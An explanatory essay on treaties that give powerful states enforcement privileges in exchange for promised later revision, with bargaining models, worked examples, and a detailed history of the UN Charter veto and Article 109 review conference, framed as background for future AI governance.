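# International agreements that reserve enforcement to powerful states and promise later revision, and what they imply for AI

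## Unequal enforcement now, revision later: how the bargain works

Some international agreements give a few powerful states special power to start enforcement action against a violator, block it, or escape it themselves. The other members accept this inequality at least partly because the agreement also provides for its own later revision. The United Nations Charter of 1945 is the best-known case. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto enforcement action, but the Charter also provides for a conference to review its terms. Negotiators made comparable exchanges over satellite communications in the 1960s, nuclear weapons in 1968 and Iran's nuclear programme in 2015. Anyone drafting binding rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must now decide whether to combine unequal enforcement with a promise of later revision.

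A weaker state must accept unequal enforcement immediately, but the promised revision may never happen. Whether the state should agree depends on what it could expect outside the agreement, how long it must wait for the revision, and who can block it.

### Binding agreements and who enforces them

A treaty binds a state once the state consents to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. International law then obliges the state to carry out the treaty in good faith, but no police force enforces that obligation. When a state breaks a treaty, the other parties can stop meeting their own obligations to it, cut off money or trade, take the dispute to a tribunal if the treaty provides for one, or, in extreme cases, use force. Each of these responses also burdens the state that uses it, so the states that can bear the burden tend to do most of the enforcing.

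Some treaties contain no punishment clause even where one would seem useful. Koremenos (2011), a political scientist who studies treaty design, argues that states may omit the clause on purpose, to keep flexibility or to bring in very different parties, and that everyone understands punishment to remain possible. Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, interprets her result in terms of power, arguing that strong states prefer unwritten, informal enforcement. He also reports Marcoux and Urpelainen's contrary argument that influential states agree to many written enforcement clauses only because nobody can credibly use them. On either account, the text of a treaty is weak evidence about who can enforce it.

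A *reserved enforcement right* is a power to start, block or escape enforcement that an agreement leaves to named or dominant states. The simplest form is a veto, which lets one state stop action that every other member wants. An exemption means the rule doesn't apply to its holder, so the holder can't violate it. Weighted voting gives each state a share of control, often based on its money or market, and a state with a large enough share can block decisions alone. A unilateral trigger lets one state start enforcement even if all the others object. One example is the *snapback* procedure in the Iran nuclear deal, which restores lifted sanctions unless there is a decision to stop it.

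When members disagree about a penalty, a veto blocks it, which suits a state that fears action against itself or its friends. A state that expects the others to become unwilling to act is better served by a unilateral trigger, because the penalty then goes ahead despite the disagreement.

### Clauses that provide for change

A *revision clause* is any treaty term that provides for later change, and some deliver much more than others. An *amendment* changes the treaty text and usually needs ratification by states, so a legislature in a powerful country can block it years after diplomats have agreed to it. An *adjustment* changes limits or technical terms, and a treaty body can make one without a new ratification. A *review conference* is a meeting where the parties examine how the treaty works. It may not have the power to change anything, so a state that secures only a review conference is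 guaranteed a discussion of the treaty but not a revision.

Other clauses set a time for the change. Under a *sunset clause*, an obligation or right ends on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. An *interim agreement* is fully binding, but the parties intend to replace it with a definitive one after a stated time or event.

A *default rule* settles what happens if the parties fail to agree on a revision. The old terms may continue, lapse or change automatically. The rule determines which side has to persuade the other. If the old terms continue, the states that like them can keep them by doing nothing. If the terms lapse, every state that values the agreement, including the privileged ones, has to negotiate again. Two treaties with the same revision date and the same language about future equality can give weaker members very different prospects if their default rules differ.

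Many international agreements are made for a limited time. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, describes a sample of 234 agreements that her research project, the Continent of International Law, drew at random from the United Nations' treaty series. They date from 1925 to 2004 and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. More often than not, states designed such agreements to end. *Networked Nonproliferation*, a book on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, cites her finding that about half of security treaties have a limited duration, five years on average. An end date only gives states an occasion to bargain again, and the new terms may be better or worse for the weaker side.

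### What each side gets

The stronger states' position is easier to explain. *Controlling Institutions* (Stone 2011), a book on the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the European Union, gives the fullest account of it. It argues that states with attractive alternatives cannot commit themselves to obey rules that hurt them when they care intensely about the outcome. Everyone knows this in advance, so if a treaty put such a state on an equal footing with the rest, nobody would believe its promise to comply. The state might well stay out of that treaty, whereas a reserved enforcement right, written or unwritten, keeps it in.

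In exchange, the powerful state gets credibility and legitimacy that its policies would lack without the backing of an international organisation. Stone argues that even the United States finds force cheaper and more effective when it works with one. *Controlling Institutions* treats legitimacy as resting on voluntary participation, which limits the privilege. If the leading state overrides the rules too often, other members stop seeing the organisation as worth belonging to, and it becomes less useful to the leading state. Stone thinks the IMF leaned so far towards American preferences that it lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. The opposite failure occurs when an organisation resists the leading state and is bypassed, as the Security Council was when it did not support United States policies in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq.

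The same logic explains why weaker members join. In his 2013 summary, Stone distinguishes structural power, which comes from good alternatives outside the organisation, from formal power, which comes from votes and vetoes, and informal power, which is the ability to get results by going around normal channels. He describes an exchange in which strong states take temporary control when a decision strongly affects their interests, while weak states get a larger share of formal control in ordinary times than their capabilities would earn them. A small state that signs may give up very little, since the great power would have ignored an adverse decision anyway, and the small state gains a say over routine business, which is most of what an organisation does.

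Stone's bargain is similar to the agreements discussed here, but nothing in it obliges strong states to give up their privilege later. For as long as the organisation exists, they control it in crises, while weaker states get a vote in everyday decisions. When Stone describes change, he attributes it to shifts in power and interests. He argues that as more countries become able to manipulate an organisation's agenda, deep cooperation becomes impossible without more transparent and more legal procedures. European integration stayed shallow until common interests grew strong enough for the leading states to accept formal rules in the Single European Act of 1986 and the Maastricht Treaty of 1991.

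The IMF is a less encouraging example. In 2009 its members tripled its resources, with money mainly from the United States, Europe, Japan and China, by enlarging lines of credit rather than the quotas that carry votes. China and other newer creditors therefore contributed before members had agreed on whether to give them more formal power.

The drafters of an agreement can make informal control by powerful states easier or harder. According to Stone, it is easy at the IMF because decision-making is opaque and the Executive Board is weak, so a leading state can work through the staff. Informal control is harder where judges have to justify their rulings by legal reasoning, as in WTO disputes. Stone reports that Kleine disagrees with his emphasis on power. She studied law-making in the European Union and argues that governments there depart from the written voting rules to accommodate one another's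 domestic political difficulties, and that state power plays little part. If she is right, some of what looks like privilege is mutual accommodation, and weaker members have less reason to demand its removal.

### Long terms and short terms

States are often slow to settle on an unequal agreement, even when the powerful state wants the weaker ones in and the weaker ones prefer the agreement to none, partly because of how long the agreement will last. The standard theory of cooperation in the 1980s held that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, since each can punish cheating later. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) agreed that caring about the future helps states enforce an agreement, but showed that it can also make the initial bargaining harder.

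Fearon's model has two states and two possible deals, x and y, which are points on a scale from 0 to 1, with x the higher. State 1 gets the value of the deal and so prefers x, while State 2 gets one minus that value and so prefers y. Each holds out until one of them gives in, and until then they lose value at rates c1 and c2. Fearon calls the state that loses value more slowly the more powerful one. In other words, its power is a better *outside option*, which is what a state can expect if it refuses the agreement.

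Once a deal is in place, each state decides continuously whether to keep it. State 1 will keep a deal of value z if

r × Δ ≤ ln[(a + c1) / (a − z)]

where r is the rate at which states discount the future, Δ the time it takes to detect and answer cheating, and a the short-run gain from cheating. Patience and quick detection make the left side small. Painful breakdown and generous terms make the right side large. A lopsided deal is harder to sustain because the disadvantaged state has more reason to cheat, unless that state is so weak that a breakdown would hurt it badly. Weaker states are for this reason the ones that will live with unequal terms.

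The trouble comes in the bargaining stage. The prize for holding out is the difference between the two deals for as long as the agreement lasts, (x − y)/r, and it grows without limit as r approaches zero. Patient states also lose less by waiting. If the states do not settle at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)])

In Fearon's example, the two deals lie at opposite ends of the scale, each side loses 5 from having no agreement, and the discount rate is 10% a year. With these values, the expected delay is one year, and the states agree within a year about 63% of the time. Halving the discount rate doubles the expected delay.

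A shorter agreement has the opposite effect. Fearon shows that states settle faster on average if the gains from cooperation will last only a limited time, because they have less to win by waiting. This may explain why a date for renegotiation can make a deal possible. At a discount rate of 5%, the first ten years account for about 39% of the value of a permanent stream of equal payments, and the first 25 years for about 70%. A state that accepts unfavourable terms for ten years therefore loses well under half of what it would lose by accepting them forever. The time limit reduces the loss by less than this if the parties expect the first terms to become the starting point for the next round, and Fearon thinks repeated bargaining within one organisation does create such precedents.

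The model supports only cautious conclusions. It allows only two deals, and Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer about delay once states can offer any compromise in between. His evidence, mainly from trade rounds and the early Cold War arms race, illustrates the argument but does not test it systematically. He also notes that in talks among many states, a state that holds out risks seeing the rest make a deal without it, which discourages delay. This risk applies to states whose participation is not essential, so a small country may accept unequal enforcement quickly for this reason alone, while an essential country can wait for a better offer.

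Koremenos starts from a different difficulty, which is that states often do not know when they sign an agreement who will gain most from it. In the model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001), the parties learn from experience how the gains are divided and then renegotiate. A limited term with renegotiation is worth more when this uncertainty is greater, but less when outside events affect the results so much that nobody can tell what the agreement itself has done. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) describes the duration clause as a form of insurance for states that may otherwise refuse to commit because they expect circumstances to alter their benefits. The treaty sample supports her main point, since states facing high uncertainty were more likely to choose a finite term. Her coders found high uncertainty in 60% of the agreements.

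Koremenos's clearest case of a promised revision taking place is the coffee trade. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota, which also set its voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African states, whose production was growing fast, wanted to be able to increase their shares. Koremenos argues that the dispute over shares would have been intractable without a limited term, and that the United States, which joined for Cold War reasons despite its free-market principles, would probably have refused an indefinite commitment. The parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% under the 1962 agreement to 30.8% under the 1983 agreement.

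The African exporters got their revision under favourable conditions. The old terms expired, so Brazil could not keep its share by refusing to negotiate. The countries asking for more had also become larger producers, so a coffee cartel without them would have been less useful to everyone else.

### When a promise buys consent: an illustration

To see how much a promise of revision can matter to a weaker state, suppose the state gets 4 units of benefit a year if it stays outside an agreement. If it joins, it gets 3 a year under the unequal terms and 6 a year after they are revised. The benefits arrive at the end of each year and continue forever, and the state discounts future benefits at 5% a year.

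Staying out is worth 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80 in present value. The unequal terms alone are worth 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60, so the state refuses if there is no prospect of revision. Revision adds 3 a year from the date it takes effect. That stream is worth 60 at the revision date, or 60 ÷ 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 36.8 today if revision is ten years away. Joining is then worthwhile only if the chance of revision, multiplied by 36.8, covers the gap of 20 between 60 and 80, which requires a chance of at least about 54%.

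If revision is due after 25 years, the extra stream is worth only 17.7 today. Even if revision is certain, the total is 77.7, which is less than 80, so the state should stay out. A completely reliable promise is enough only if revision is due within about 22 and a half years.

These figures assume that the unequal terms continue if the parties fail to agree on a revision. If the agreement lapses instead and the state can go back to its 4 a year, failure harms the state less, so it can accept a less reliable promise of revision.

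| Years until revision | Chance of revision needed if the old terms continue | Chance of revision needed if the agreement lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 14% |
| 10 | 54% | 31% |
| 15 | 69% | 54% |
| 20 | 88% | 83% |
| 25 | not enough even if certain | not enough even if certain |

The default rule matters most when the revision date is near. If that date is twenty years away, the rule hardly helps, because most of the loss will have happened by then. A right to withdraw has the same effect as a lapse, provided that the state's position outside the agreement is still as good as when it joined.

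A less patient government that discounts the future at 10% a year, perhaps because it may not survive the next election, needs an 86% chance of revision after ten years, compared with 54% for the patient one. The promise is therefore worth most to patient states, which in Fearon's model also bargain hardest over the initial terms.

If the weaker state instead gets only 2 a year outside the agreement, staying out is worth 40 and the unequal terms are worth 60, so it joins even without a promise of revision. It would still like a revision clause and may ask for one, but it doesn't need one to join. A promise of revision secures consent only when the outside option is better than the unequal terms and the revised terms are better than the outside option by enough to make up for the wait. A weak state's signature on a treaty with a revision clause is therefore weak evidence that the clause persuaded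 it to sign, unless we also know what the state could have done instead.

### The commitment problem

The example required a 54% chance but did not explain where that chance would come from. The powerful state promises revision when it needs the others to join, but has to deliver years later, when they have already joined. This creates a *commitment problem*, the difficulty of believing a promise that its maker will later have the power and the motive to break. In an article on the causes of war, Fearon (1995) identified this problem as one reason states fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer to fighting, because neither can be sure that the other will uphold it.

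In the illustration, suppose the powerful state gets 8 a year under the unequal terms, 5 after revision and 4 if there is no agreement. When the revision date arrives, the weaker state threatens to leave unless it gets the better terms. The threat is credible because the weaker state would get 4 by leaving and only 3 by staying on the unequal terms. The powerful state honours its promise because it gets 5 under the revised terms and would get only 4 if the agreement ended.

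Suppose instead that ten years of the unequal agreement have made the powerful state more self-sufficient, so that it would now get 7 a year without any agreement. It refuses to revise the terms, because revision would leave it with only 5. The weaker state can walk out, but it has then accepted 3 a year for ten years without getting the revision it was promised. Or suppose that the powerful state has grown no stronger, but the weaker state's outside option has fallen to 2, perhaps because it gave up a capability of its own when it joined. Its threat to leave is no longer credible, and it stays on the unequal terms because 3 is more than 2. A government that expects either outcome from the start will put the chance of revision below 54% and decline to join, although both sides would have done better with an agreement that the powerful state revised on time.

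Ordinary retaliation does not solve this problem. Many agreements survive because each side knows that the other will stop complying if it cheats. Fearon points out that this threat can fail when a deal shifts future bargaining power, because the side that loses power may no longer be able to retaliate effectively. Greater concern for the future does not help either. Tingley, another political scientist, finds that when an actor expects to lose bargaining power, valuing the future more gives it more reason to choose conflict now, because the bad years ahead matter more to it.

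A state that is at a disadvantage now but expects to grow stronger faces a different problem, which *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) examines. If it accepts terms that are hard to leave, it gives up the chance of a better deal later. Before joining, it will therefore often demand a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out, such as a withdrawal or sunset clause. The African coffee producers were in this position. A rising state can reasonably count on revision because its growth will make the others want to keep it in. A state that expects to stay weak, or to become weaker through the agreement itself, has only the promise of revision to rely on, so it needs much firmer guarantees in the text.

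Fearon adds that shifting power blocks cooperation only if the states cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining strength. Negotiators can usually find such a division when the benefits are money or market shares. This is much harder when the agreement decides who may hold a capability that is itself a source of power, as happened with nuclear weapons and might happen with advanced AI. A state that gains power under the first agreement then has less reason to honour the revision, and the states that would have to insist on it are less able to do so.

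## The UN Charter: why smaller states accepted the veto

Fifty governments unanimously approved the United Nations Charter in San Francisco on 25 June 1945, according to the US State Department's *Introductory note by the Editor*, and their delegates signed it the next day. Many of those governments had spent two months attacking the veto. The Charter kept the veto but also included Article 109, which provides for a review conference, and scholars disagree about whether that article explains why they signed. If it does, a promise of later revision can win consent to very unequal enforcement. Otherwise, the promise was closer to a consolation, and the smaller states signed for other reasons.

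### The Council's powers and its voting rule

The Security Council began with eleven members. China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States held permanent seats. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, elected the other six for two-year terms. The Council can decide that a situation threatens the peace, order all UN members to cut off trade or diplomatic relations with the state responsible, and turn to military action if those measures are not enough. UN members must carry out the Council's decisions, but Assembly resolutions are only recommendations.

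*Research note on the UN Charter*, a background paper by van der Merwe and Hadshar for the research group Forethought, adds that the drafters expected the Council to have serious forces of its own. Members were to supply troops when asked, and a Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, was to direct them. By 1948, the Cold War had left that committee with nothing to do. But in 1945, a government deciding whether to sign had to assume that the Council might one day deploy an army.

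Small states had a stronger formal position in the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War set up in 1920. The League decided almost everything by unanimity, so every member had a veto. James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, counts up to 15 vetoes in the League's Council and 58 in its Assembly, and blames them for much of the League's paralysis. The UN Charter took the veto away from every state except the five permanent members of the Security Council, and made the Security Council's orders binding on the states that had lost it.

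The veto comes from Article 27, although the word does not appear there. In the 1945 text, a decision on a procedural matter needed any seven of the eleven votes. A decision on any other matter needed seven votes including "the concurring votes of the permanent members", so one permanent member could defeat it by voting no. The one exception is that a state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council considers its peaceful settlement under Chapter VI. No such requirement applies to enforcement decisions under Chapter VII. A permanent member therefore cannot vote on the Council's recommendations for settling its own dispute, but it can block sanctions or force against itself.

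In practice, the Council later softened the veto rule slightly by not counting a permanent member's abstention or absence as a veto. This allowed it to pass its resolutions on Korea in June and July 1950 while the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings.

Because decisions needed seven votes, the five permanent members could not act without at least two of the six elected members, and any five elected members could stop a decision by refusing to support it. But no small state could protect itself alone, as it could have done in the League.

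### Why the sponsoring powers insisted on it

Four governments sponsored the San Francisco conference: the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. Their officials had written most of the Charter the previous autumn at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington. James shows that the political leaders of all four countries wanted a veto in nearly all cases, so the common account that Stalin forced it on reluctant Americans is mostly wrong. The four governments disagreed over whether a permanent member could use the veto in a dispute to which it was a party. American, British and Chinese negotiators thought it should have to abstain. On 13 September 1944 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador to the United States, rejected that idea outright, and the published proposals listed the voting procedure as still under consideration.

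The Soviet Union had practical reasons to hold out. It would be the only communist state among the permanent members and could expect to lose votes. The League had expelled it for attacking Finland, which Stalin resented and cited when he justified his demand. The United States and Britain risked less by abstaining in their own disputes, since they expected friends on the Council to vote their way.

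The United States also began to see advantages in the Soviet position. In 1943 Sumner Welles, then the second-ranking official at the State Department, had said that no power should be able to veto action against itself. But by 8 January 1945, according to an American memorandum that James cites, President Roosevelt was worrying about what would happen if a quarrel between the United States and Mexico came before the Council and the United States could not vote. At Yalta in February, Churchill was inclined to accept Stalin's view by the first evening, while his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, kept arguing against it in front of the Americans. The compromise required parties to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted this "Yalta formula" on 7 February, and it became Article 27.

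The other party that would not give way was the United States Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote. In 1919 it had kept the country out of the League, largely over an article that seemed to oblige members to defend one another's borders. To avoid another defeat, Roosevelt put senior senators from both parties on the delegation. Arthur Vandenberg, the most important Republican among them, was pleased to find the veto "so conservative from a nationalist standpoint". Harry Truman, who became president when Roosevelt died thirteen days before the conference opened, wrote in his memoirs that "without such a veto no arrangement would have passed the Senate". The Senate approved the Charter in July by 89 votes to 2.

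Truman's remark is a politician's recollection from ten years later, but it fits what others said at the time and Stone's argument that a powerful state cannot credibly promise to obey a body that might act against its vital interests. The terms for bringing the Charter into force also gave the demand legal weight. The Charter would take effect only when all five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it, so any one of the five, but no single smaller state, could prevent the organisation from existing.

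### The campaign in San Francisco

Delegations proposed hundreds of amendments. Herbert Vere Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, was the most persistent critic of the veto and offered several replacements for the voting rule in the great powers' text. One would have required three permanent members to vote no to block a motion. Another would have referred a vetoed matter to a regional organisation.

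He accepted a veto over the use of force, because the great powers would have to do the fighting, but his main argument was that the veto should not extend to discussion. "What we object to is a veto on a talking match," he said. He thought a permanent member should not be able to stop the Council from investigating a dispute or trying to conciliate the parties merely because it disliked where the inquiry might lead.

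Nobody was sure which decisions the veto covered under the Yalta formula. The committee responsible for the Council's voting rules took up the veto on 17 May. Australia's two leading delegates reported in a cable to their government that New Zealand had asked the four sponsors exactly which decisions it covered (Forde and Evatt, 1945, *Forde and Evatt to Chifley*). Only Britain's delegate, Alexander Cadogan, answered, giving his personal opinion that a permanent member could not block an inquiry into a dispute. On 22 May the smaller states put 23 written questions to the sponsors, including who would decide whether a matter was procedural and therefore exempt from the veto (question 19).

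The five great powers drafted their reply among themselves. The US State Department's *Minutes of the Fifty-Fifth Meeting (Executive Session) of the United States Delegation* (1945) show Leo Pasvolsky, who had led the American drafting of the Charter, presenting a text on 26 May that deputies of the five had prepared that morning. The five could not agree on it. Time magazine reported that all of them thought the Yalta agreement itself could not be changed, but that the United States, Britain, China and France wanted to publish an interpretation that went a little way toward meeting the objections. The Soviet Union held to the formula's exact wording. In early June it went further and claimed that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute.

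The Soviet demand that the veto cover discussion of disputes nearly ended the conference. Truman had already sent Harry Hopkins, who had been Roosevelt's closest adviser, to Moscow to talk about Poland, and Hopkins raised the matter with Stalin on 6 June. Stalin asked Molotov what the problem was, called it "an insignificant matter" and accepted the American position. Gromyko confirmed the change in San Francisco the next day. Minutes in the US State Department papers record Secretary of State Edward Stettinius telling his delegation that the Soviet Union now accepted a procedural vote for discussion. Stettinius later wrote that there would have been no United Nations if Stalin had backed Molotov.

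The smaller states had won little more than the right to have a dispute discussed. The sponsors' reply, published on 8 June, put investigation and conciliation under the veto. They reasoned that a Council inquiry may start a chain of events that ends in enforcement, so a permanent member must be able to block the inquiry. On question 19, they replied that the problem would rarely arise, but that if it did, the veto would also apply to deciding whether a matter was procedural. A permanent member could thus use one veto to classify a question as substantive and a second to defeat it. James, a practising lawyer, thinks the smaller states might have done better not to ask.

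Evatt still pressed his amendment, which would have removed the veto from the Council's mediation and conciliation but kept it for enforcement. Tom Connally, the Texas Democrat who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, spoke against it. By his own account, he told the delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they could also say "We tore up the charter!" He then ripped up his copy of the draft and threw the pieces on the table. In answer to another proposal, he said the United States could make an alliance with Britain and Russia instead.

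The committee voted on the night of 12 June. Within minutes, Evatt sent a cable (*Evatt to Chifley*, 1945) reporting ten votes for the amendment, twenty against, fifteen abstentions and five delegations absent. New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba had supported Australia. Belgium, Canada and India were among the abstainers, although Evatt said they had earlier declared support for his general position. He called the result "remarkable evidence of general approval".

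That was generous to his own side, but the abstentions matter. The committee then approved the Yalta formula by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. (Sharei, a legal scholar who worked from the conference record, dates this vote to 13 June, while James gives 20 June.) Only Colombia and Cuba voted against it, so at least eight of the ten delegations that had voted to narrow the veto did not oppose the formula.

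Committees in San Francisco decided matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of the delegations voting. Even if all fifteen abstainers had joined Evatt, his amendment would have had 25 votes to 20, well short of two-thirds. If the fifteen who abstained on the Yalta formula had voted against it, the count would have been 30 to 17, or just under 64%, and the formula would have failed. The discontented states therefore had enough votes to leave the Charter without a voting rule for the Council, but too few to adopt a different rule, and they chose not to block the formula.

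### What Articles 108 and 109 provide

Anyone who disliked the result could look to the Charter's last substantive chapter, which sets out two ways of changing the text.

Under Article 108, the General Assembly adopts ordinary amendments by a vote of two-thirds of its members. The Council has no vote on the proposal. An amendment comes into force for every member once two-thirds of the members have ratified it, including all five permanent members. It can therefore bind a small state that opposes it, but not a permanent member that does.

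The first paragraph of Article 109 allows a conference of all members for a general review of the Charter. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any seven members of the Council must both approve its date and place. The word "any" means that the veto does not apply to the Council's vote, so no permanent member can prevent the conference alone. However, the Council then had eleven members, only six of them elected, so the elected members needed at least one permanent member to vote with them. Each state has one vote at the conference.

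Under the second paragraph, the conference may recommend any alteration by a two-thirds vote, but the alteration takes effect only when two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members, have ratified it. Article 108 sets the same ratification requirement.

The third paragraph contains the provision that later advocates call the promise. If no conference has met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, a proposal to call one automatically goes on that session's agenda. The Assembly can then approve the proposal by a simple majority instead of two-thirds, though it still needs the votes of any seven Council members. For the 51 original members, the three routes work as follows.

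| Route | Votes needed to begin | Votes needed to propose a change | Ratifications needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 108 | None | 34 in the Assembly | 34, including all five permanent members |
| Article 109(1) and (2) | 34 in the Assembly and any 7 in the Council | Two-thirds of the conference | 34, including all five permanent members |
| Article 109(3), at the tenth session | 26 in the Assembly and any 7 in the Council | Two-thirds of the conference | 34, including all five permanent members |

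The easier vote after ten years makes it easier to call a conference, but no easier to amend the Charter. A state that wanted to change a single article would not need a conference, since Article 108 lets an amendment reach ratification without a vote in the Council. The advantage of a conference is political. It opens the whole Charter to negotiation at once, so that states can trade one change for another, and it forces a permanent member that wants to keep the old terms to refuse in public. The default still favours that member, because the 1945 terms continue if the Assembly votes the conference down, the conference cannot agree, or one permanent member declines to ratify.

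The delegates foresaw the last of these possibilities. The Charter neither permits nor forbids withdrawal, but the committee that dealt with amendments declared that the organisation would not try to keep a member that wished to leave because an amendment had won the necessary majority but failed to be ratified. A state could therefore leave if a permanent member refused to ratify an amendment it wanted, but it could not bring the amendment into force.

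### Did the promised review win their consent?

Sharei (2016), in *Reconstructing Article 109(3) of the UN Charter*, argues that most of the states in San Francisco accepted the Charter in return for a promise to review it. If he is right, the permanent members still owe the other states something. Campaigners for UN reform have taken up this view. The Article 109 Coalition formally launched in 2025, and the Stimson Center (2026), a Washington research institute, describes the coalition's purpose as delivering on a promise made when governments finalised the Charter.

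Contemporary sources support part of this. Finkelstein (1955), writing as the tenth session approached, traced Article 109(3) to many states' fear that the five great powers would together dominate the organisation. He added that most delegations resented the implication that they were permanently inferior. Time reported in June 1945 that the small nations had placed great hopes in improving the Charter by later amendment. Truman encouraged those hopes when he closed the conference, telling the delegates that the Charter, like the American constitution, "will be expanded and improved as time goes on", and that nobody claimed it was final or perfect.

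But Truman did not say that his government would ratify any particular change, and the American constitution, to which he compared the Charter, is also very hard to amend, a similarity he may not have intended. The clause was vague enough for reporters to misread it. One article in Time reported that the conference had provided for a convention to review and amend the Charter within ten years, when the clause only guaranteed that the proposal for a convention would be put on an agenda. The magazine's fuller account correctly described the best that the small nations could get as a convention at no specified date, under rules that safeguarded the big powers' control. Time's reporters understood this in June 1945, so the diplomats who had negotiated the clause could understand it too.

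The rival reading is that the smaller states accepted the veto because otherwise there would have been no organisation. Connally said so bluntly in his speech, and the permanent members jointly repeated it after the Moscow talks. The votes also support this reading, since the states that could have blocked the formula abstained. Charles Malik, a delegate from Lebanon, wrote in his diary that "power politics and bargaining nauseate me", which suggests that he did not think he had struck a fair exchange.

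The smaller states also had a poor alternative. Outside the Charter they would have faced the same three victorious powers, possibly joined in the alliance Connally had mentioned, and they would have had no assembly and no right to bring a dispute to anyone's attention. Like the state in the earlier illustration, they would have been worse off outside than under the unequal terms, so they had reason to sign with or without a promise of revision.

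Several of the veto's critics agreed with part of it, so fear of losing the organisation was not their only reason for accepting it. Finkelstein reports that most states thought the Charter allowed the veto to be used too widely, but accepted it as necessary within limits. Evatt's concession about the use of force rests on the same judgement, that the Council could hardly order an army into action against the will of the states that supplied it. The French government first presented itself as a champion of the less powerful and then took a permanent seat. A French diplomat cabled Paris that the veto might sometimes be an annoyance, but could also stop the Council from "meddling unduly in affairs which are our own".

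The smaller states also had some leverage. Before the conference, American officials had worried that the smaller nations might abandon the project if the Council lacked authority over disputes involving its own permanent members. The sponsors made concessions on discussion and on the powers of the Assembly, and the review provision in the third paragraph of Article 109 was another. But no delegation appears to have made the review a condition for signing. Evatt had more reason than most to claim credit for the review, but in his cable he claimed moral support for his view of the veto and did not mention Article 109.

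The rival reading therefore better explains why these states signed, while Sharei's better explains why the Charter includes the review clause. Most governments had already decided to sign, and the clause made that decision easier to defend at home. The clause would be stronger evidence for Sharei's reading if some delegation had been ready to leave without it, but the only credible threats to walk away came from the states that held the veto.

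### Which parts of the veto were avoidable

Even if the great powers would have stayed out of the UN without a veto, they might have joined with a more limited one, so some of what the smaller states accepted in June 1945 may have been unnecessary.

Some kind of veto for the United States and the Soviet Union was almost certain. Van der Merwe and Hadshar reason that the US Senate required one for the United States, and that the Soviet Union would then have needed one too. James argues against treating the veto as inevitable, but still concludes that the United Nations could not have existed without vetoes for at least the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain.

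The number of permanent members was much less fixed. Roosevelt considered a seat for Brazil and wanted China included as a counterweight in Asia, while Britain wanted France as a counterweight in Europe. France indicated before the conference that it would not take the seat, but changed its mind after Stettinius courted it. Both accounts treat the French veto as an accident of a few weeks' diplomacy, but both draw on Stephen Schlesinger's history of the conference, so they are not independent evidence. France's decision hurt the smaller states not only by adding a veto but also by removing the one sizeable power that might have led them. Schlesinger thought the campaign against the veto gradually collapsed after that decision.

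The veto's scope is harder to judge. Stalin gave up the veto over discussion in a few minutes, which suggests that other less central parts of the Soviet position may have been negotiable. In late May, four of the five permanent members wanted a milder interpretation, and Cadogan, speaking only for himself, had said that the veto should not apply to inquiries. So three weeks before the committee voted, it was possible to imagine a Charter that let one great power block sanctions but not an investigation.

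By then, however, the permanent members had united behind the veto. One British participant suspected that the smaller states' many different attacks on the veto had led its holders to assert it more strongly. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, who describe their conclusions as tentative and based on twenty hours' work, argue that later practice did more harm than the text, because within a couple of years the United States and the Soviet Union had both used the veto on matters well short of war and peace. This is true of the Soviet Union, but the United States cast its first veto only in 1970. They also concede that the Cold War made a broad reading of the veto likely whatever the drafters wrote.

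In 1944, three of the four governments at Dumbarton Oaks opposed letting a permanent member veto enforcement against itself. Removing that right would probably have meant founding the UN without the Soviet Union. By early 1945, Roosevelt and Churchill could also imagine disputes in which they would want the veto themselves.

The requirement that every permanent member ratify any amendment matters most for later revision. It follows almost automatically from the veto, because otherwise two-thirds of the members could amend the veto away over a permanent member's objection. A government that would not join without the veto would therefore insist on control over amendments too. A veto that lapsed after ten years unless the members renewed it was conceivable, but Truman would have had to explain to the Senate why the protection it had demanded would run out in 1955, and Stalin would have had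 to trust the votes of an Assembly in which he had few allies.

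## The UN Charter: the review conference that was never held

No review conference had met by the General Assembly's tenth annual session in 1955, so the Charter required that a proposal to call one go on the agenda. John Foster Dulles, who had worked with the American delegation in San Francisco and was Secretary of State by 1955, said it had "only been possible" to win acceptance of the Charter by assuring an opportunity to review it. Haner, a political scientist who supports a review, quotes him in Foreign Policy in Focus (2026). The remark supports Sharei's reading of 1945, though it is an American's account of why the smaller states signed.

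### A decision without a date

On 21 November 1955, in resolution 992 (X), the Assembly decided that a review conference "shall be held at an appropriate time", and added that the review should take place under "auspicious international circumstances". It also created a committee of all UN members to propose a date, a place and procedures. The United Nations list of that session's resolutions gives the vote as 43 to 6, with 9 abstentions. The Security Council agreed on 16 December in resolution 110 (1955), by nine votes to one with one abstention. The Soviet Union voted against and France abstained, but the veto did not apply to this decision.

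The UN had 60 members at the time. Under the easier rule for the tenth session, the proposal needed 31 votes in the Assembly, and under the ordinary two-thirds rule it would have needed 40. It received 43, so the concession the smaller states had obtained on the voting threshold did not affect the result.

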